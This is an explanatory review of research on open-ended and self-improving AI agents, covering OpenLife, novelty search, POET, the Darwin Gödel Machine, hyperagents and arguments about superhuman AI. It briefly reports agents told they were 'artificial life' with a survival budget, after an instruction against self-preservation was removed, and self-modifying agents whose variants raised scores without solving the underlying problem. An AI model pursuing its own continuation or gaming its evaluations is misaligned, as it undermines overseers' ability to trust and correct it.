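In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access for about twelve weeks. The agents had long-term memories, and a timer woke them at intervals. Each began with $600 to pay for its own computing, and running out counted as death. The agents wrote essays and built websites, and one composed more than a thousand pieces of music. None earned enough to survive, so the researchers began paying each a basic income of $15 a day. One agent later sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. The researchers found the agents much better at solving problems they were given than at finding problems whose solution would help them survive.

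At first these agents mostly reacted to messages. The software they ran on came with an instruction that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, Masumori and colleagues removed this instruction and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of messages that agents sent without a recent prompt from anyone then rose sharply. The researchers think the new wording probably caused much of the change, but they altered other parts of the system in the same period and can't separate the effects.

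The studies disagree most about whether an agent without a task does anything at all. The island agents had a stronger model than most of those in the public-service study, as well as far more time, lasting notes and repeated encouragement to continue. Richer surroundings alone don't seem to explain the difference. Kozachek and Srivastava compared their results with 1,000 runs in a nearly empty folder, and there too the agents produced something in only 16% of open-ended runs. However, both settings consisted of files and had no objects to handle, such as a rock to throw.

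Surroundings may have more influence on what an active agent does. Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy when it had only a notepad and an operator to talk to, whereas Opus 4.7 built things when it had a body and blocks. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Sonnet 4.5 also behaved differently in two settings. It showed all four signs of play on the island, but stuck almost entirely to one potion in the potion game of Molinaro and colleagues. The variety of a model's goals in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to their variety in another.

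### Is this curiosity?

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current language-model agents are not curious. In their view, such an agent samples different actions from a model that stays the same, whereas a curious agent improves its model of the world and acts in order to improve it. They set out five conditions:

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the episode because of what it observes.
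3. It chooses actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the model's *context*, the text it can currently read.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject someone else has chosen. An agent that also meets the fifth has open-ended curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues propose behavioural tests of the first four conditions for systems whose inner workings are hard to inspect. They say that until someone runs those tests, the right conclusion is that curiosity "has not been demonstrated", not that the system isn't curious.

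The island agents meet the first condition at least sometimes. Agent 1 wrote down the height it expected a block to reach and compared it with the result. Its forecasts were rough; in a later experiment from a raised platform, it predicted 54 units and measured 62.

The proposed test of the second condition is whether an agent makes smaller errors on new predictions after it has made some observations. Cloos and colleagues instead measured success at tasks. The experienced agents scored higher, which suggests that they could better predict what would happen on the island, but Agent 12's notes on jumping show that experience could also leave an agent with a worse prediction than it might have made by guessing.

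The third condition is the hardest to establish. While falling, Agent 1 threw a block to test its explanation, which is a clear case of acting to learn, but Agent 12's twenty-fifth drawing can't have taught it much about the island. Researchers could test the condition by offering an agent several equally useful actions and seeing whether it prefers the most informative one, then removing the signal behind that preference and checking that the preference disappears. They could switch off the reward of an agent trained on learning progress, but the island agents have no separate signal of this kind.

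The evidence is strongest for the fourth condition. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest clearing an agent's context while keeping its stored knowledge, and then clearing both. The island experiment came close to this. Hourly resets cleared the context, agents with blank notes had neither context nor stored knowledge, and deletions removed one piece of knowledge at a time. The main difference is that the researchers measured what the agents could do rather than how well they could predict.

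The agents meet the fifth condition fairly well, since nobody asked them to study thrown blocks. However, the island and the six commands limited the questions the agents could ask, and the researchers had planted the discovery about the rock.

One reply to Amayuelas and colleagues is that a language model does learn during an episode, because its predictions improve as it reads more about its surroundings. They accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions, but object that such learning is lost with the context and doesn't determine what the agent does next. An agent that keeps written notes can avoid the loss by rereading them after a reset. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves allow an agent's predictions to be written hypotheses.

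*Voyager* keeps a library of skills, but it has no component that scores the agent's predictions and directs the agent to where they could improve. The island agents sometimes did this in their reasoning, though nothing in their design made them do it regularly. They also rarely deleted notes, so their notes kept growing, while a model can read only a limited amount at once. The study therefore documents some curious investigations, but it doesn't show that the agents were curious in general.

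### Prompt, imitation or disposition

An agent's activities could come from its prompt, from imitation of human writing or from a lasting disposition of the model.

The influence of the prompt seems to depend on the model. Nachkov and colleagues' agent explored its folder only when the instructions encouraged it to, while the island agents did much the same things whether or not the prompt described a curious character. But no study removed every invitation to act freely. All the reported island runs kept the message about doing whatever the agent wanted, and a plainer request to continue might have produced less play or more waiting.

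Szeider considers training on human writing the most plausible explanation for what his agents did. The island agents' pastimes also look borrowed from people, since nothing about a rock and twelve cubes suggests bowling or the constellation Orion. Cloos and colleagues reply that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned new facts about a world they had never seen. That shows real learning, but it doesn't show where the goals came from, because an agent can take the idea of bowling from human writing and still have to learn how the rock behaves when it lands.

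The case for a lasting disposition rests on how consistently each model behaves. Szeider's striking results are weak evidence of this, because he ran each model only three times and kept the randomness of its output low, which would make the runs similar anyway. Kozachek and Srivastava have better evidence. The ranking of their ten models by how often they produced something was similar in the full and the nearly empty folders, with a correlation of 0.79. This is evidence that the models have a stable tendency to produce things, but it doesn't show that they have stable goals. Apertus-8B, which produced something most often, wrote only boilerplate in about half of its open-ended runs with the public-service records.

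A habit particular to one agent may come from its memory rather than its model. The six OpenLife agents became easier to tell apart by what they wrote unprompted, but they ran on four different models and each built up its own memory, so either could explain the differences. On the island, Agent 12 began its sessions by reading a list of the figures it had already made, then picked one that wasn't on it. Another agent given the same list might also have taken up drawing, but nobody has yet tested this by swapping the agents' notes.

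## AI-generating algorithms

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of designs, copies some of them with small random changes, and repeats. Engineers normally have it copy the designs that come closest to a target. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) instead had it copy the designs that behaved least like anything the search had produced before. Agent 12 on the island followed a similar rule when it kept choosing figures it had not made before.

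Some researchers hope that searches of this kind will one day produce general AI. The searches create many agents, and some also create the agents' tasks. Any goals the agents have could therefore come from the agents themselves, from the search algorithm or from the people who wrote the algorithm.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through mazes. The usual method scored each network by how close to the exit the robot finished. Because the mazes had dead ends near the exit, a robot that drove into one could score better than a robot partway along the correct route, and the algorithm would then discard the more useful network.

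Novelty search ignores the exit. It describes a robot's behaviour by the place x where the robot finished, and gives it the score

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing places of other robots. These come from the current population and from an *archive* of earlier robots that were unusual in their time. In the maze, dist is the squared distance. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours finished 1, 2 and 2 units away scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot in a crowded corner, 0.1 units from each of its neighbours, scores 0.01. The researchers checked separately whether any robot had reached the exit.

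| | Selecting for novelty | Selecting for closeness to the exit | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs that solved it | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average attempts needed | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs that solved it | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the exit worked no better than selecting them at random. Lehman and Stanley explain this by *stepping stones*, intermediate results that lead to a solution without resembling it. To escape from a finger trap, for example, people have to push their fingers together before they can pull them out. Selecting for progress discards such results, but selecting for novelty can preserve them because they are different. In a second experiment, with a two-legged robot, novelty search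 produced networks that made the robot walk significantly further than networks selected for walking distance did. Once the search has found several ways of falling over, a robot has to stay up for longer to do anything new.

The last row of the table shows where novelty search struggles. With the walls gone, a robot could earn a high score by driving to another empty spot outside the maze, without learning anything about getting through it. Success also depended on how the researchers described behaviour. When they used only the distance from the exit, robots in different parts of the maze could count as the same, and novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A search without a target can therefore still rely on a person's judgement about which differences matter.

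Novelty search doesn't set goals. It copies robots that ended up somewhere different without having difference as a goal. Its only fixed criterion is the formula for ρ, which Lehman and Stanley wrote.

### Clune's proposal

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed applying this kind of search to AI itself. He wrote that most researchers follow a "manual" path, in which they invent the building blocks of intelligence, such as memory, attention and planning, one at a time and assume that somebody will eventually combine them. He listed dozens of these blocks and doubted that people could fit so many together by hand. An *AI-generating algorithm* would automatically discover the blocks and how to combine them. Clune's plan has three pillars.

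The algorithm would design *architectures*, the patterns in which the parts of a neural network connect. By 2019, automatic searches had found image-recognition networks that outperformed the best human designs on a standard test.

An AI-generating algorithm would also discover *learning algorithms*. People normally write the rule by which a network changes with experience. Clune describes an outer process that trains a network on many different tasks, so that the network gets better at learning new ones. The network's activity can then come to act as a learning rule. Evolution did something comparable when it produced brains that learn within a lifetime.

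For Clune, the hardest pillar is *generating training environments*, including the reward for success in each. He prefers to keep generating varied problems along with their solutions, expecting that general AI will eventually emerge as one of the solutions. The alternative is to select environments by how intelligent they make the agents that train in them, but a useful measure of intelligence would give no guidance for most of the search. Clune borrows the example of trying to evolve intelligent life by giving IQ tests to bacteria, which would all score zero, so the test couldn't identify the promising ones.

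This leaves open how to reward the program that generates the environments. Clune's most promising suggestion is to reward an environment if agents trained in other environments learn it faster than untrained agents do, and still have something to learn there. The first condition excludes environments that have nothing in common with the others, and the second excludes those that are too easy or too hard. OMNI-EPIC later used a language model to assess whether a new task was interesting.

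Clune thought this path more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, though with "high uncertainty". He gave several reasons:

- Learned systems tend to replace hand-designed ones. From about 2012, for instance, networks that learned their own visual features displaced features that engineers had spent years designing.
- An AI-generating algorithm can easily make use of more computing power as it becomes available.
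- Small teams can start on it at once, whereas combining the building blocks by hand might need an effort like the Apollo programme.
- Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence, so the approach can work.

The main difficulty with this approach is the amount of computation it needs. Evolution shows that a simple process can produce intelligence, but it took a planet and billions of years, so it doesn't show that such a process is practical to run on a computer. Clune accepts that the manual path needless computation, and says he would be much more confident in his own path if vastly more computing power appeared overnight. He predicts that researchers will find shortcuts by working out how environments contributed to evolution. No one knows how much computation those shortcuts would save.

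The historical argument is also weaker than it looks. The vision systems of 2012 learned their features, but people still designed the networks and the training. Clune's prediction is hard to test, too, because he says that a manual approach that ended up learning everything from a few simple principles would look more like an AI-generating algorithm. Large language models learn a great deal from a fairly simple procedure, yet they depend on human-designed networks and human writing, so either side could claim them. (Clune also warns that people would have less control over the values of an AI produced in this way, which a later section discusses.)

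### POET: inventing terrains and learning to cross them

Clune was already working on the third pillar with colleagues at Uber. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman et al., 2019) presented an algorithm that creates obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. A list of numbers describes each course's features, including tree stump height, gap width and ground roughness. Each course has its own walker, controlled by a small neural network. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses 100 points if it falls, and needs 230 to pass.

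POET begins with one pair, a flat course and an untrained walker, and then repeats these steps:

1. **Train.** Each walker practises on its own course.
2. **Mutate.** From time to time, POET copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and changes some of their numbers. It might raise the stumps from 0.4 to 0.6.
3. **Test the new course.** POET tries an existing walker on it. If the walker scores below 50, the course is too hard for now, and if it scores above 300, the course is too easy. POET discards both kinds and gives priority to new courses that differ most from earlier ones.
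4. **Transfer.** POET tries walkers from other courses on each course. If one does better than the resident walker, a copy of it takes over.
5. **Retire.** When there are more than 20 active pairs, POET removes the oldest.

Transfer lets POET use one environment as a stepping stone to a better solution in another. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET copied the course, added small stumps, and put a copy of the walker on it. The copy kept tripping, and eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred it back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching walker and went on to score 349. With the same amount of training, the crouching walker reached only 309.

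To find out whether all this was necessary, Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each one directly with the same learning method. They made five attempts per course. These were the best scores, against a pass mark of 230:

| Course | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
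| Very large steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps together | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. Standing still earned no further reward, but it avoided the penalty for falling.

In a fairer comparison, new walkers trained on a series of courses that gradually became more like the target, with as much training as POET had used to solve it. This often worked for the easiest group of targets but failed for the two harder groups. POET without transfer didn't solve any course in the hardest group. In the full version, about half of transfer attempts produced a better walker than the one already paired with the course. So the benefit came partly from moving skills between courses, not just from increasing the difficulty slowly.

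These comparisons favour POET in one respect, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. They show that POET solved courses that direct training could not, but not that it would solve a course chosen in advance, which Wang and colleagues say it can't guarantee. POET also needed a lot of computation for such a simple world, with each of the three main runs taking about ten days on 256 processor cores.

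POET can only invent obstacle courses. Clune points out that the list of numbers it uses to describe them can't describe a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. *Enhanced POET* (2020) adds that the original algorithm still had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

Unlike novelty search, the algorithm sets new tasks. But the walkers don't choose their courses, and the same formula always rewards them for moving forward. If the whole system counts as one agent, it chooses what to practise much as an autotelic robot does, using a rule about difficulty and novelty that its designers wrote, but its goal on every course is still to walk to the other end.

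### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the early 2000s Schmidhuber described a *Gödel machine*, a program that could rewrite any part of itself. The machine makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected success (*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). Such proofs are infeasible in practice. For example, giving a coding assistant another tool might help or confuse it, and engineers usually have to test the change to find out.

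Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Each agent in their system is a Python program that uses a language model to solve coding problems. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system improves it as follows:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent is more likely to be picked if it scores well and has few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
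2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes a new feature, and writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on ten problems, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent solved 20.0% of the test problems from SWE-bench, which require changes to existing Python software. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They had also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best.

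The archive mattered here, as it had in the maze. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. A version that always modified the latest agent did worse, because one bad change made later improvements harder. A version in which the first agent made all the changes also did worse, because that agent never got better at making them.

Some of the gains carried over to a different language model and a different benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside the agents, the first agent scored 19.0% and the best agent 59.5%. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the first agent's 20.0%. Some variants raised a score without solving the underlying problem.

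Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine can change only how they solve coding problems. They can't change which problems count, how the system scores their solutions, or how it picks parents. The system also carries out only part of Clune's plan, because people supplied the tasks and the agents rewrote only the software around a language model whose weights stayed the same. Retraining the model would have been far more expensive, and the researchers left it for future work. Even without retraining, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

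Later systems changed how the search picks parents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family of descendants, so it can favour an agent that leads to better ones over an agent with a higher score of its own. Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 problems and its descendants solved 10 of 40, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 24 of 40. Including the agents themselves, A's family solved 32% and B's family 56%, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

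### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting its own code, which would not be true of a skill like writing poetry. No agent could edit the handwritten procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next change.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, removed this restriction. A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts. The task agent solves problems, and the meta agent modifies the program, including the meta agent itself. The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and on writing reward functions for training a four-legged robot. Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. These are the median scores on new problems, with 1 as a perfect score for paper review:

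| | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper review exaggerate the improvement. The first agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the correct format. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted version was also not statistically significant, but hyperagents clearly did about as well without anyone adapting them.

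The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With the meta agent held fixed, the score rose from 0 to 0.630 in 50 rounds. The original meta agent made no progress in the same number of rounds. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620, while moving only the task agent gave 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. During the earlier runs, the hyperagents had written a tool for tracking results and a memory for ideas of what to try next, both of which are useful for almost any subject.

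This is good evidence that a program can learn to improve programs, but there is much less evidence that such improvement speeds itself up. When the researchers ran the full system for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experience gave the first group a head start, but perhaps no higher final score. Zhang and colleagues say that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

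Hyperagents also search for means, but these now include ways of finding better means. In the robot experiment, they wrote reward functions for another learner, but each function served a goal that people had specified. The set of tasks and the scoring method stayed fixed throughout, as did the rule for picking parents in the main experiments.

### Changing the evaluator

Relying on a fixed test is a problem for tasks that have no good test. Researchers can check a computer program by running it, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a scientific paper is good. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore evolve the judges along with the agents they judge. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

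The search runs in periods called epochs. In a search for better paper writers, for example, one fixed AI reviewer scores every paper during an epoch. Meanwhile, the system evolves other reviewers and tests them on papers that people have accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer that agrees best with the human decisions replaces the current one. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because seven acceptances out of ten from a lenient reviewer don't mean the same as seven from a strict one.

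This produced better programs even where a reliable test already existed. On DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks, the researchers added an evolving code reviewer to the ordinary tests. The best agent solved 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluation. Both used GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. At a higher setting, the agent reached 85.7%, but the same model in a simple standard program reached 83.0%, so most of the ability came from the language model, which the search didn't change.

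The results for writing are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers from the best evolved writer and 21.8% from the comparison writer. One of the four came from the same evolutionary process as the winning writer, and no human reviewer saw any of the papers. The reviewers also disagreed widely, with one accepting 86% of the best writer's papers and another 5%. In mathematics, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system that people had engineered for olympiad problems. Without the grader that had evolved alongside it, the prover scored about the same as the engineered system, and the engineered system produced more proofs with full marks.

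Changing the reviewer did correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the comparison search accepted them up to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The search found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates but was less accurate.

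Of these systems, the Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closest to changing its own goals. It keeps the description of the goal, "write a good paper", and replaces the function that measures success. A writer that did well in one epoch may therefore do badly in the next without having changed. But people chose the human decisions that a new reviewer has to match, the rule for replacing reviewers and the extra reward for rejecting AI-written papers. The search is for a better way to measure what people already wanted, so the new scoring functions are closer to instrumental goals than to final ones.

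### Who is building these systems

Overlapping groups of people did much of this work. Clune helped create POET at Uber, and his laboratory at the University of British Columbia developed the Darwin Gödel Machine with Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. *Darwin Gödel Machine* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Jenny Zhang, its first author, then led the work on hyperagents during an internship at Meta, and Clune was again a co-author. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The Red Queen Gödel Machine came from a mostly separate group at the University of Cambridge, the chipmaker NVIDIA and several other institutions.

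Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* states that the system improves more as it gets more computing power, and suggests that such systems could soon outperform hand-designed ones. The paper about the system makes more cautious claims. Its best agent matched openly available agents on SWE-bench but fell short of the best commercial ones, and whether a longer run would close the gap was an open question. Sakana AI researchers also worked on the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate AI research from start to finish, which they described in *Nature* in 2026. Richard Socher's company, Recursive, is also pursuing self-improving AI.

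## Open-endedness and the claim that superhuman AI requires it

Novelty search and POET keep producing new things without aiming at a particular one, and some researchers think AI can't greatly surpass people without this property. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend that view in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), a position paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference. Their argument rests on a formal definition of open-endedness, and it looks stronger or weaker depending on how one reads that definition.

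### A definition with two conditions

The definition involves a *system* that produces a series of *artifacts* and an *observer* who tries to predict them. An artifact can be anything the system makes, such as a design, a policy, a task or a proof. Suppose the system is a research laboratory, the artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student outside it. After reading the first t papers, the student predicts the contents of a later paper, number T. The student's *loss*, ℓ(t, T), measures how wrong that prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over any randomness in what the laboratory produces.

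The system is *novel* if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

No matter when the student stops reading, each remaining paper is eventually followed by one that the student would predict less well.

The system is *learnable* if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A system is open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. A series of papers, for example, is learnable for a student if reading more of the earlier papers always improves the student's prediction of a given later one.

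Suppose the student's expected loss is simply T − t. After three papers, it is 7 for the tenth paper and 8 for the eleventh, so papers further ahead are harder to predict. If the student reads five more, the loss for the tenth paper falls from 7 to 2. Both conditions hold. Now suppose the observer is watching static on a television and already knows its statistics. The loss is the same for every frame, say 5, however many frames the observer has seen. Nothing gets harder to predict and nothing gets easier, so neither condition holds. A series can also meet one condition without the other:

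| Expected loss | Artifact 10, after seeing 3 | Artifact 11, after seeing 3 | Artifact 10, after seeing 8 | Novel | Learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T − t | 7 | 8 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 (static) | 5 | 5 | 5 | No | No |
| T | 10 | 11 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 24/t | 8 | 8 | 3 | No | Yes |

In the third row, the artifacts keep getting stranger but are unrelated, so studying the old ones doesn't help the observer predict new ones. The artifacts in the fourth row are like repeated rolls of a loaded die. The observer gradually learns how the die is loaded, but later rolls are no harder to predict than earlier ones.

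Hughes and colleagues let the observer's choice of loss determine what counts as interesting, so the formulas have no separate term for it. A student who cares about methods, for example, will measure errors in predicting a paper's method and ignore its font. The observer has to choose the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, an observer could disregard the laboratory's papers, imagine a more interesting series and call the laboratory open-ended on that basis.

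The novelty condition is weaker than "endlessly novel" sounds. If the expected loss is 1/t − 1/T, it rises with T and falls with t, so both conditions hold. Yet after 100 artifacts, no later artifact can produce a loss above 0.01. The system meets the formal definition of open-endedness even though its surprises shrink towards zero. But the learnability condition is very strict, since a single confusing paper that made the student's predictions worse would disqualify the laboratory. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a looser version, in which extra experience only has to be unlikely to increase the loss.

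Because no observer can watch a system forever, Hughes and colleagues call a system *finitely* open-ended if it meets both conditions up to some time horizon, and *infinitely* open-ended if it meets them over every horizon.

The earlier definition by Sigaud and colleagues requires only novelty and lets the observer decide what counts as new. If a program prints the whole numbers in order, an observer who treats every unseen number as new would have to call it open-ended. Under the definition by Hughes and colleagues, the program stops being novel once the observer understands counting and can predict every number. That definition also excludes static, which an observer could otherwise count as new in every frame. Sigaud and colleagues were mainly interested in problems where an agent learns a growing repertoire of skills for reaching goals, and they wrote that a gap remained between their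 definition and what developmental researchers mean by open-ended learning.

### AlphaGo, AdA, POET and a language model

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became superhuman partly by playing against itself. Hughes and colleagues treat the successive versions of its policy during training as the artifacts. AlphaGo's moves surprised strong human players, who can play better against it after studying those moves but still lose to later versions. AlphaGo is therefore both novel and learnable for these players.

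Whether AlphaGo counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy for Go, and judged each version of AlphaGo by how often it won against that strategy, would never find a version novel. An average player would find the later versions novel but would eventually stop learning from them, because their style would be too unfamiliar to imitate. Go also has a finite number of positions, so improvement must eventually end, and AlphaGo can be open-ended only up to a finite horizon.

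A system can meet both conditions and still have serious weaknesses. Other researchers later found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that beat programs modelled on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero. Self-play had kept producing better policies without fixing these weaknesses.

AdA is an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with about 25 billion possible tasks, giving priority to those from which it could learn most. As training went on, the agent succeeded at more and more kinds of task that it had not practised. Someone trying to predict what it would be able to do next would have kept finding new abilities, and the order in which it acquired them would have helped with the predictions. After about a month, the novelty began to level off because the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network were limited. Hughes and colleagues therefore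 call AdA finitely open-ended, with a horizon of about one month, and expect that ten times as much computation would almost certainly have carried it past that point.

In POET, each artifact is an obstacle course paired with a walker. Random changes to the courses make later ones unpredictable, but each change is small, so a course's ancestors are a good guide to its features. POET reaches an end when walkers can cross every course that can be described by the list of numbers it uses.

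Hughes and colleagues use large language models trained on a fixed collection of text as an example of systems that aren't open-ended for any observer who can model the training data. The model has learned the patterns in that text, so the patterns must be learnable. An observer who learned them too would eventually find nothing new in the model's output except randomness, as with the television.

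That observer is far more capable than the ones in the other examples. No person can learn all the patterns in a large part of the internet, and Hughes and colleagues accept that such a model may look open-ended to people because human memory is limited. They make the same point about someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles, which stay new and keep building on one another until the reader starts forgetting the early ones. AlphaGo would also fail if it had to be novel to an observer who had mastered everything about Go. The examples therefore show that each of these systems is open-ended for some observers for a while, not that game-playing programs have a property that language models lack.

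Hughes and colleagues also mention two exceptions to the argument about fixed data. First, developers retrain their models on new data, including conversations with users, so the data isn't really fixed. Second, a model can combine ideas in its context and test the results against something outside itself, which in principle could keep producing new artifacts without retraining.

### Goals and open-endedness come apart

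A system can be open-ended without choosing its own goals. The first example of an open-ended system that Hughes and colleagues give is AlphaGo, whose goal throughout training was to win at Go. Another of their examples, biological evolution, has no goal at all. An agent can also choose all its goals without being open-ended. GPT-5 chose its own goals in the potion game, but it chose one potion so consistently that an observer would soon have predicted its choices almost perfectly.

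Hughes and colleagues write that the series of goals an agent sets itself can be open-ended, and that pursuing those goals can give it new experience to learn from. Autotelic learning is therefore one way to build an open-ended system, alongside evolutionary search, self-play and programs that generate tasks for other agents. Even if superhuman AI had to be open-ended, it wouldn't necessarily have to choose its own goals.

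### The argument from superhuman AI

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superhuman AI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Invention and discovery are among those tasks, so it must make discoveries that no human can match.
2. Making such discoveries requires an endless supply of products that are both new and learnable.
3. Training on a fixed dataset can't provide that supply.
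4. Developers who want superhuman AI therefore need open-ended methods.

Hughes and colleagues suggest combining a language model with a process that keeps generating and testing new things. The model can generate variations on existing ideas and predict which ones people would find interesting, as in OMNI, while the process selects what to keep and what to try next.

The claim that superhuman AI must excel at discovery is mostly a matter of definition, and fairly safe. Even if "superhuman" meant only doing existing office work better than anyone, it would include a good deal of discovery, because research is existing work too.

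It is much less clear that excellent discovery has to be endless. An AI that made better discoveries than every human scientist for fifty years and then ran out of ideas would be superhuman by any ordinary standard, but only finitely open-ended. The requirement is quite modest if a finite horizon is enough, since AdA met it for a month in a simulated playground. Requiring an infinite horizon seems too strong, because nobody knows whether human science would meet that standard. Hughes and colleagues point out that people accumulate knowledge by open-ended invention, individually and as societies. That makes open-endedness a plausible explanation of how humanity came to know so much. But a superhuman AI by definition only has to do better than humans, not keep making discoveries forever.

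The discoveries don't obviously have to be learnable either. An AI might design drugs that work better than any human chemist's but follow no pattern that people can see. Each new drug would be as unpredictable as the one before, so the series would fail the learnability condition for human observers, even though the drugs cured patients.

Even if a superhuman AI had to be open-ended, developers would not necessarily need open-ended methods to build it. The title of Hughes and colleagues' paper claims that superhuman AI must be open-ended, but much of the paper argues for using open-ended methods to make it. Their own examples show that an open-ended method can produce a system that isn't open-ended. POET is an open-ended method, but a walker that has learned to jump over stumps can't invent anything. AlphaGo's training was open-ended, but once it stopped, the program had a fixed policy and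 produced no new ones. It could still beat the best human players, so the finished AlphaGo was superhuman at Go without being open-ended, at least by the standard that Hughes and colleagues apply to their AlphaGo example.

Hughes and colleagues link the property to the method by claiming that open-endedness is a skill an AI can learn only from experience. To keep surprising and teaching an observer, the AI has to adapt to what it has already produced and to what the observer now believes. Written records rarely show how to do this. Scientific papers, for instance, usually present a finished result and leave out most of the failed attempts. Hughes and colleagues think nobody is likely to be able to collect a dataset containing this skill efficiently in advance, though they don't say such a dataset is impossible. They say the fastest route is to imitate the scientific method by making guesses,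 testing them and adding what survives to the store of knowledge.

This argument is a reasonable case for letting AI systems learn from experiments. It gives weaker support to the claim that open-endedness is "essential" for superhuman AI, because it concerns the fastest route and depends on how much a model can infer from an incomplete record. Whether training on existing text can go far enough is largely an empirical question, and Hughes and colleagues made a forecast about it in 2024.

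### Whether gains from passive data levelled off

They predicted that the improvement of models "trained on passive data by scaling alone will soon plateau". Passive data, such as web pages and books, exists regardless of what the model does. Developers use it for *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Most developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning.

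Researchers can measure pretraining separately by giving the model part of a text and looking up the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the *pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and at a probability of 0.6 the loss would be 0.51.

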